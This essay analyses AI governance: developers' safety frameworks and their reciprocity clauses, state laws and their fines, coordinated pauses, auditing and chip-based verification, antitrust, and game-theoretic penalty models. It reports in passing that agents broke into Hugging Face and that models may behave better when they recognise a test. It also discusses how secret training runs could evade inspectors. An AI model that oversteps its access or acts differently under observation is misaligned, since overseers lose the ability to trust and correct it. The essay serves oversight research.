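By late 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signers had published a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent.

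These are strict standards for a young industry, and the study graded the companies' documents rather than their conduct. It found that the frameworks generally did not specify the capabilities at which a company would pause development. The Seoul signers had promised to stop in some circumstances but mostly left those circumstances undefined, so it would be hard to show that any of them had broken the promise.

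A possible breach did come to light after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The company made the model widely available weeks before it published a safety report. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. Nobody was responsible for deciding who was right, and the letter was the strongest sanction available.

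### Permission to relax if a rival does

Reciprocity does appear in the safety frameworks that developers wrote for themselves. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had no reciprocity clause. The April 2025 version added one that applies if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

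Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific. It presents some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and warns that Google's adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta's framework of the same month also depends on what rivals do, because it reserves its most serious risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A Meta model would not meet that definition if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible.

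Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2025, a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The third version, of February 2026, went further and dropped the general commitment to stop training more capable models whenever safeguards were not ready. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company now promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. That test gives a developer that is unsure whether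 it leads considerable freedom to continue.

The companies have serious reasons for these clauses. A safeguard against misuse may achieve little if criminals can use a rival's unprotected model, and it still costs the company money and irritates legitimate users whose requests its model refuses. Protecting weights from theft has the same weakness, because a thief needs to steal only one model of a given strength. Anthropic also argues that if careful companies held back alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and those that stopped would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

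A conditional promise may also be more honest. Kovenock and Thursby warned that a treaty can require more than its members will sustain, and a company that expects to abandon an unconditional promise under pressure does better to say so in advance. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms may be in this position, wanting to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

Whether a second careless developer adds much risk depends on the kind of danger. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 10 percent chance of disaster each year. If the danger comes from a few criminals who would use whichever unprotected model was available, a second model might leave the chance at 10 percent. But if the danger is that a model will itself do something disastrous, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale at Hugging Face, each model is a separate source of risk. Two independent risks of 10 percent combine to 19 percent,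 and five combine to 41 percent. The fifth developer adds less than 7 percentage points and might sincerely call its contribution small, though the five together create about four times the risk of one.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the offender is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it limits how far OpenAI can lower its protections only relative to the worst company. If every developer adopted the same clause, the others could all lower their protections to just above the level of the least careful one.

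The clauses also resemble an escape clause with no panel to review its use. The company that would save money by relaxing its safeguards decides whether a rival's are comparable. Bagwell and Staiger's analysis of trade suggests that such a clause works only if using it has a drawback for the user. Here the main drawback is the public announcement, which may embarrass the company but may also suit it if it wants to blame its rival.

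### A punishment that lands on the public

Trade retaliation can hurt bystanders such as Florida's citrus growers, but a developer that retaliates by relaxing its own AI safeguards spreads the harm much more widely. Its rival loses only the commercial advantage gained by being less careful, while everyone else faces two careless developers instead of one.

A threat of this kind could still protect the public if it deterred enough deviations. Suppose the public's expected loss in the two-developer example is 0 when both developers comply, 4 when one deviates and 10 when both do. Each deviation by the other developer would then lead to a loss of 4 if the careful developer kept its safeguards, or 10 if it responded in kind. Reciprocity would therefore have to prevent more than 60 percent of the deviations that would otherwise occur for the public to be better off. If the loss with two careless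 developers were only twice the loss with one, reciprocity would have to prevent more than half.

The developers' clauses are unlikely to work well as deterrents. The companies present them as permission to adapt to a more dangerous world, and no company has committed to invoking them. A rival considering a hasty release would have to guess whether anyone would respond and how strongly.

Mistakes also do more harm. If the two developers in the earlier example with a 10 percent false-alarm rate punished each other by dropping safeguards, the public would face two careless developers for about one period in six, even though neither had broken the agreement. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation reduces this danger, but a company can seldom inspect a rival's safeguards closely enough to be sure.

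A fine or the loss of customers or chips could deter the same violation without making anyone less safe. Reciprocity would also do less harm if each company instead promised in advance to adopt a stricter measure once named rivals had done so. Trade negotiators cut tariffs this way for decades, and Anthropic's separate list of measures for the whole industry could be a starting point.

### Three state laws and the size of their fines

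California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House accord. The law applies mainly to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, whether or not they have signed any agreement. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

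New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also carries civil penalties. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The accord's signers have promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires them to.

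These laws supply the penalty and the enforcer that the voluntary promises lack, and New York's fines rise with repetition, as Ostrom would recommend. The amounts are very small for the companies concerned:

| Company | Annual revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent (2025) | About $403 billion | 78 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Meta (2025) | About $201 billion | 2.6 minutes | 8 minutes |
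| OpenAI (2025) | About $13 billion | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| A developer at the $500 million threshold | $500 million | 17.5 hours | 2.2 days |

Suppose OpenAI could release a model a week earlier by skipping a test, and the model would bring in a tenth of the company's 2025 revenue over a year. The extra week would be worth about $25 million, so if the state caught such omissions 80 percent of the time, the fine would have to exceed $31 million to remove the gain. The real figure would be higher because OpenAI's revenue has grown since 2025. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or about 11 days' revenue.

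A small fine may still matter, because several violations can bring several fines, and an official finding can alarm investors or help people who sue for damages. The reporting deadlines may do more good than the fines, since a company that must report an incident within 72 hours cannot keep it from rivals and the public for months. But the deadlines help only if the company notices the incident and does not hide it. A $1 million fine gives a company little reason to report an incident when hiding it could save billions.

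Congress could also override the state laws. It has already tried to override state rules on AI, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation that might replace them. If Congress removed the state laws without passing its own, the accord, with its unstated consequences, would be most of what remained in the United States.

SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary framework enforceable by fining the developer for failing to follow it, but it leaves the framework's reciprocal clauses in force. A developer that lowered its safeguards after a rival's release would comply with that part of the law if it met the framework's conditions for doing so. It could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California therefore has much less power over a company that openly weakens its safety promises than over one that secretly breaks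 them.

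## A coordinated pause between developers

The White House accord lets each company develop AI as fast as it likes. Other proposals would have developers slow down or stop together, which is much harder to enforce. A company that carried on could take the lead while its rivals waited, and it could hide most of the work.

### From a failed test to a joint halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer stopped. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none of them could be confident the others would follow.

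Later that year the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. As Felstead describes it, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the capability, look for ways to make it safe, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

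If only the developer with the failed test had to stop, reporting the failure would give its rivals a lead. A joint halt lets it keep its place, so it has less reason to hide the result. But it still has a reason to avoid difficult tests, since failing one would trigger a halt. When a rival's model fails, it can also argue that its own model is not similar enough to be covered. Someone other than the developers would therefore have to choose the tests and decide which models a halt covers.

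The scheme comes in several versions, from voluntary to legally required:

| Version | Who checks | Who punishes a developer that carries on | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer tests its own models | The public, by criticising it | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Formal agreement | The signers, by whatever means they arrange | The other signers | High |
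| Shared auditor | One auditor with a separate contract with each developer | The auditor, if its contracts let it | Lower, but still present |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The government | Very low |

In the voluntary version, a developer that fails its own test can keep the result secret. A formal agreement gives rivals a right to complain, but they cannot see what happens inside one another's companies. A shared auditor would help if it reported its verdict to every signer, as the neutral third party does in Park's model. A law could provide both a checker and a penalty, but only in the country that passed it.

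OpenAI went through part of this sequence in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the company paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Under coordinated pausing, developers of similar models would also have had to pause.

### The offers of 2026

Anthropic had said the month before that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and outsiders could verify it. Its *When AI builds itself* warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Its Claude models were already writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems.

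Some firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are in the same position. The only penalty in the offer is that Anthropic would presumably resume work if another developer cheated. The essay acknowledges that a credible pause would also need to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that governments could not enforce a pause on a powerful state that refused to comply, even if they could reliably detect cheating. This is a serious problem for a worldwide pause, but a less serious one for an accord among American companies, because their own government can fine them or take them to court.

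On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask any company to slow down. They were mostly asking for the option of slowing down later, and they left open who would check compliance and who would punish violations.

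Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law hindered agreement. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said pacing did not mean halting training, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

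The rival chief executives answered within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know they were only trying to shape regulation in their own favour.

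Sacks's challenge is a reasonable test of sincerity, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Amodei conceded that even a joint slowdown among American companies can last only as long as their lead over China. If they are six months ahead and stop completely, Chinese developers catch up in six months. If they work at half speed, Chinese developers catch up in twelve, by which time the Americans have done six months' work. Either way, they gain only six months of extra time, less than the year or two Amodei wants. To gain more, they would need Chinese developers to slow down too, or export controls that kept China further behind.

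By November Amodei was emphasising legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June his company had said it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are compatible if he was ruling out only a long or general halt, but a rival wanting to accept the June offer would have good reason to ask whether it still stood.

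AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. It defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction, so a checker would at least know what to look for.

### What outsiders can check

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to check. Scher and colleagues pointed out that the largest sites are hard to hide, but they were unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a group of 1,000 advanced chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a group that size would take about 29 days to reach the 10²⁴ operations that their draft treaty allows for one training run.

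A very large training run occupies many chips for weeks or months, so cloud providers and electricity companies would probably notice the demand, though they might not know its purpose. Anthropic says that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos and that the inputs to training have many other uses.

Outsiders can see public releases and test the released models directly, but a limit on releases would not cover what companies do internally. Nolan reports that one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release.

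Documents can show what tests a company says it ran and what it decided afterwards. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An outsider who can ask for any document therefore learns more than one who reads only what the company publishes.

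Interviews with staff may expose a lie in the documents. A secret project has traditionally needed many engineers, any of whom might talk if the accord protected them from dismissal. This check is likely to weaken as AI does more of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, with Claude writing most of it. Anthropic thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity, but a secret project may still need fewer people.

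### What is hard to see from outside

A better training method may be a few lines of code, or exist only in a researcher's head. Developers could keep improving their methods during a pause in large training runs, then move ahead quickly when it ended. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, after a one-year pause, a training run of the old size would achieve what previously took three times as much computation.

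The experiments behind such methods can be very small. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. An inspector who counted chips or monitored electricity use would not notice a project that size.

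The same project shows how hard it is to judge the quality of safety work. Its score was impressive, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. An auditor can count a company's safety tests and researchers, but it takes an expert to tell whether the tests measure the right things, and experts may disagree.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. In 83 percent of pairings of a random test with a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test. A clean test result may therefore be weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

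This would weaken any penalty based on test results. In the earlier example with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, two periods of mutual punishment were enough to deter cheating. If models recognised tests often enough to cut the detection rate from 80 to 40 percent, the two developers would need eight periods.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. They could compare the computing time in a data centre's records with the projects staff had declared, and ask about any difference. They could also see whether managers had overruled a safety team. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

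The evaluators would not see everything, since a company could run a secret project at another site or through a contractor. The company itself can also fail to notice an incident, as when Hugging Face detected OpenAI's intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. The evaluators' findings would help the other signers only if the contract let evaluators announce a violation without the company's approval.

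Auditors have begun to work out how much access they need. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits require deep, secure access to non-public information. An accord could state which level each commitment requires. Checking whether an incident report was late might take only a brief review, while verifying a promise not to train models in secret would require continuous access.

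Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to and can fine them heavily. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much for similar work would eventually apply for those jobs, and that evaluators paid the same would depend on the industry for their income. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

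Even an evaluator that depends on the company it evaluates may find something the company missed, but other signers could not safely base penalties on its verdicts. A common fund could pay evaluators at a rate no single company controlled, and evaluators could agree not to work for any signer for two years after leaving the role. The accord could also treat withdrawing their access as a violation, since a company could otherwise cut them off just before they found something.

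### Chips that keep records

Features built into chips could show how a company uses its computers without revealing all its secrets to outsiders. In a system Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a log of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints matched the log, partly by repeating short stretches of training.

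Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors read the records of 300 chips at random, they have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the run. If the run uses only 100 chips, the chance falls to 26 percent. The chance is zero for chips in a building the inspectors do not know about, so they would also need records of how many chips each buyer had bought.

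Other designs would restrict what chips can do, such as by preventing them from connecting in groups large enough for frontier training or by requiring a licence that expires. All of them work only if the owner cannot tamper with the chip, and companies would have to modify or replace the many chips that lack these features. The records also cannot show whether a permitted run tested a safety method or a way of making models more capable. An embedded evaluator could more easily find that out, and the chips would make it harder to hide a run from the evaluator.

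### Rules that go out of date

A pause could fail even if every developer obeyed it, if its compute threshold were too high. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a pause with the same threshold would not have covered it.

A much lower threshold would also soon become outdated. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ would have forbidden R1, which appeared in January 2025. But on the same estimate of progress, a run within that limit could match R1 about 15 months later, in the spring of 2026. To keep the permitted capability constant, the signers would have to lower the limit by almost 9 percent every month.

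Developers could instead base the rule on what models can do, but capability tests also go out of date. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a test that just covered today's best model would need tasks eight times as long a year later. METR found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

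Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's suggestion that the company with the top-ranked model should give everyone else access to it but not use it to develop frontier AI itself. The rule needs no fixed numbers because it would always apply to whoever was ahead. However, the runner-up could use the best model to build a better one, and the next company could then do the same, so the frontier would still advance. The leader would also have a reason to keep its best model out of the rankings. Howard does not favour slowing down; he was describing what he thought a company that does favour it should accept.

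An accord could include a procedure for changing its limits. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority of members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all members without a new treaty. Such changes normally take effect after six months. At the recent rate, the length of tasks AI can do would almost triple in that time, so an AI accord would probably need a review every three months, with power to act immediately if a test stopped being informative.

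If the old limit stays in force when the signers cannot agree on a change, a company that benefits as that limit grows weaker can simply block the vote. The limit could instead tighten on a published schedule unless an independent panel found this unnecessary. The panel should make these decisions rather than the companies, because a majority of rivals could otherwise choose a test that only the leader would fail.

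### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without considering any justification. Agreements among competitors to limit output normally fall into this group, and a joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

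Even if a court decided that AI safety deserved a fuller hearing, Felstead warns, it might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow an industry to argue that competition itself is dangerous. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction.

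The features that make a pause enforceable also make it easier to challenge in court. A commitment, a duty to notify rivals, verification and consequences for cheating all help prove that an agreement exists. If rivals apply the penalties, the companies may also appear to be joining together to exclude a competitor. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress manufacturers that refused to supply shops selling copies of its members' designs. The guild held its own hearings and imposed fines, and the Court objected to a private body exercising such powers.

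On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint does not claim that the safety concerns are false.

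The plaintiffs are therefore citing public promises as evidence of a conspiracy, when those same promises could help developers trust one another to hold back. The case may fail, since general statements of support fall well short of a detailed agreement, and the companies may not have slowed down at all. But it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep any future commitment vague.

The possible damages are large, because a successful plaintiff can recover three times its loss. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm as falling on paid subscribers. If the companies have 20 million such subscribers in the United States, each paying $20 a month, and a six-month slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions by a tenth, the loss would be $240 million and the damages $720 million. New York's maximum fine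 for a repeated safety violation is $3 million, so developers could owe far more for keeping an agreement to slow down than for breaking a safety law.

### Exemptions and the companies already in front

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sets out several remedies. They would protect different parts of an accord:

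| Remedy | What it would protect | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| An exemption like the one for sharing cybersecurity threats | Exchange of safety information | An agreement to stop development |
| An amended law on joint research | Temporary halts linked to specific risks, with damages limited to actual losses | Companies would still have to justify the halt |
| New guidelines from federal antitrust agencies | Cooperation the agencies describe as acceptable | Lawsuits by states and private plaintiffs |
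| A Justice Department review of one proposal | That proposal, as far as the department is concerned | The same lawsuits |

The existing law on joint research excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to change it to exempt a coordinated pause. The exemption would also have to mention penalties explicitly, or signers might be free to stop together but not to punish a company that carried on. A statute that required developers to stop when a model crossed a dangerous threshold would be simpler, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a statute.

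Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The executive branch has been less receptive. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for broad protection that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson, the FTC chairman, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. But in 2024, he opposed withdrawing the old guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so he may prefer guidelines to an exemption.

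Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". Their suspicion is understandable. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. A slowdown could protect the company's position.

Whether a coordinated pause would entrench the leading developer depends on the form of the limit. If every developer must slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays in front, whereas a common cap on capability lets the companies behind it catch up. A cap is therefore less likely to entrench the leader, but also less attractive to it. Under either form, expensive compulsory tests could still keep out small companies. An antitrust exemption for the pause would be easier to defend if it expired after a year or two, covered only named tests and halts, and let any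 developer join on the same terms.

Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for every form of cooperation. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than participants in the debate suggest (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Companies could start with shared tests and incident reports, which don't restrict anyone's output, while they wait for Congress or the agencies to decide about pauses.

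### What a violator could lose

If the signers could lawfully punish a developer that broke a pause, they would have several penalties to choose from:

| Penalty | Who would apply it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeited deposit | An independent account holder, after the auditor's verdict | Quick, and known in advance | A rich company may treat it as a price |
| Contract damages | A court or arbitrator | Uses familiar law | Slow, and limited by provable harm |
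| Loss of shared information | The other signers | Easy to apply at once | May make the violator less safe |
| Loss of computing power | Chip makers and cloud providers | Can stop a forbidden run | Some developers own their chips |
| Loss of customers | Customers, each deciding separately | Little antitrust risk | Works only after the violation is public |

A deposit is probably the most practical option. Signers would pay it when they joined, so nobody would have to collect money from an unwilling company. But it needs an accurate auditor. The auditor in the earlier example wrongly faulted 5 percent of complying developers. At that rate, with a verdict every three months, almost one innocent developer in five would lose its deposit within a year. If a second, independent auditor had to agree, the figure would fall to about 1 percent, though the two would catch only 64 percent of violations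 instead of 80. The accord could freeze a deposit when the first auditor finds a violation and take it only if the second agrees.

Contract damages, like equivalent retaliation in trade, depend on the harm a rival can show. American courts enforce a sum set in advance by the contract if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is meant to punish. Courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law, so a developer might violate a pause and then escape damages by arguing that the pause was illegal.

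Signers could stop sharing information with a violator the same day. But a developer that no longer hears about new attacks or dangerous model behaviour may cause an accident that hurts everyone, so it would be safer to withhold commercially useful research and keep sending warnings.

Cutting off computing power is the only penalty in the table that could stop a secret training run before it finished. It would work best against developers that rent from cloud providers. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it would be much harder to cut off. Cloud providers may also be reluctant to lose a large customer, and several of them compete with the developers they supply. If rivals jointly asked a provider to refuse service, they would risk the same objection that the dress manufacturers faced. A government order, or a condition that the provider had already written into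 its contracts, would be easier to defend.

Customers can penalize a developer by leaving, even if the accord's signers don't agree to act. Banks, hospitals and government departments could require their AI suppliers to keep an auditor's approval, and cancel the contract of any supplier that lost it. This would put steady pressure on a company that skimped on testing. It would do much less to deter a developer conducting a secret training run, because the developer might expect customers to come back for a better model.

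## Models of an AI race, the size of the penalty and the speed of the response

A deposit deters cheating only if it is larger than what a developer could gain by breaking the rules. But auditors make mistakes, so honest developers will sometimes forfeit deposits too, and may refuse to join if the deposits are very large. Even a well-chosen penalty will not deter a developer that expects to win the race before anyone can collect it.

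### A fine large enough to deter and small enough to accept

Suppose a developer can stay outside an accord, join and follow the rules, or join and secretly break them. Staying outside is worth 0. Membership is worth V, perhaps because customers prefer members, and following the rules costs C. A member that cheats avoids C, gains a further G and spends H on hiding what it does. A cheat pays a fine F with probability p_cheat, and an honest member pays it by mistake with probability p_honest. The expected payoffs are

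following the rules: V − C − p_honest × F

cheating: V + G − H − p_cheat × F.

Following the rules is better than cheating if

F > (G + C − H) / (p_cheat − p_honest),

and better than staying outside if

F < (V − C) / p_honest.

For example, let V be 0.48, C 0.20, G 0.35 and H 0.10, in billions of euros. If the auditor catches half of all cheats and wrongly faults 6 percent of honest members, any fine between 1.023 and 4.667 works. These inputs are illustrative, so the range is no guide to what a real accord should charge. It is more useful for seeing what would narrow it:

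| Change to the example | Lowest fine that deters cheating | Highest fine honest members accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Auditor catches 25 percent of cheats | 2.37 | 4.67 |
| Auditor wrongly faults 20 percent of honest members | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Membership is worth half as much | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Cheating gains six times as much | 5.00 | 4.67 |

Halving the detection rate more than doubles the fine needed to deter cheating. A fine of 1.46, which was well inside the original range, would no longer deter anyone, though the signers could still fix this by raising the fine. If detection fell below about 16 percent, no fine would work. No fine would work under the last three changes in the table either, because the fine needed to deter cheats is more than honest members would accept.

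Membership may be worth less when few developers belong. In the example, V is 0.80 multiplied by the share of frontier computing that the accord covers and can verify. That share is 60 percent; at 30 percent, no fine would be workable. The ozone treaty had a similar tipping point, although lost trade caused that one.

Members could relax the upper limit on fines by sharing the proceeds equally, much as the steelmakers of 1926 paid into a common fund. If all six members of an accord are honest, each expects to get back as much as it pays, so mistaken fines would no longer deter it from joining. A member that cheated would recover a sixth of its own fine, so the lowest workable fine would rise only from 1.02 to 1.23. An independent auditor would have to decide who pays, because every member would profit from a rival's fine.

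The calculation covers one developer making one decision, and it assumes that the developer can and will pay.

### Slowing down careless developers

*To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a model of an AI race in which developers copy strategies that have worked well for others rather than calculating their own best strategy. The model therefore shows which strategies spread through an industry. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues used this model to study penalties.

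Two developers race to complete about 100 steps of work and win a prize of 10,000. A careful developer advances one step per round and pays for its precautions. A careless one advances 1.5 steps per round in the main examples, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned.

Two careless developers finish in about 67 rounds instead of 100, so each round of work earns them 1.5 times as much if they escape disaster. They do better than two careful ones if the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33 percent. But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/4.5, or about 78 percent. When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, developers end up careless even though they would all be better off if everyone were careful.

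Han and colleagues tested reciprocity in this model by adding developers that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move, but safety did not improve. A careless rival gains half a step in the first round. The other developer can match its speed from then on but never makes up the half step, so it loses the entire prize. In the two-developer example, by contrast, retaliation works because the deviator's advantage ends when the other developer responds.

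A careful developer can do better by slowing its rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it. Suppose this slows the punisher as much as the rival. If the penalty is strong enough to stop the rival, punishers tend to displace careless developers at all risk levels from 33 to 78 percent, even though they stop their own work too. With a penalty three-quarters as strong, they do so only when the risk is above about 56 percent. Careful developers that don't punish can then spread, which gives careless developers a chance to return.

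Taking away a careless developer's income for a round made little difference. The two developers together earn only 4 per round from the market, while the prize is equivalent to 100 per round. This suggests that fines on current revenue may do little in a race for a much larger prize, and that delaying the offender would do more.

But when punishers can slow others with little loss to themselves, they also suppress careless development at risks below 33 percent, where it leaves everyone in the race better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They find that rewards, such as careful developers helping one another work faster, avoid it. Rewards are generally weaker than penalties in the range where safety needs support, partly because developers that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown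 and penalties when it is clearly high.

The 33 percent threshold is too high for AI, because a disaster in the model harms only the developer that caused it. If each disaster also harmed the public as much as it harmed the developer, careless racing would stop being worthwhile overall at a risk of about 17 percent. A catastrophe that did far more damage to the public would lower the threshold much further.

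### Penalties only for those who promised

A regulator may not know how dangerous a technology is until companies are already using it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore models a race in which developers choose whether to promise to be careful. A promise takes effect only if both developers in a race make it. If one developer then breaks the promise, the other developer or an outside institution slows the violator down. A developer that openly refuses to promise faces no penalty.

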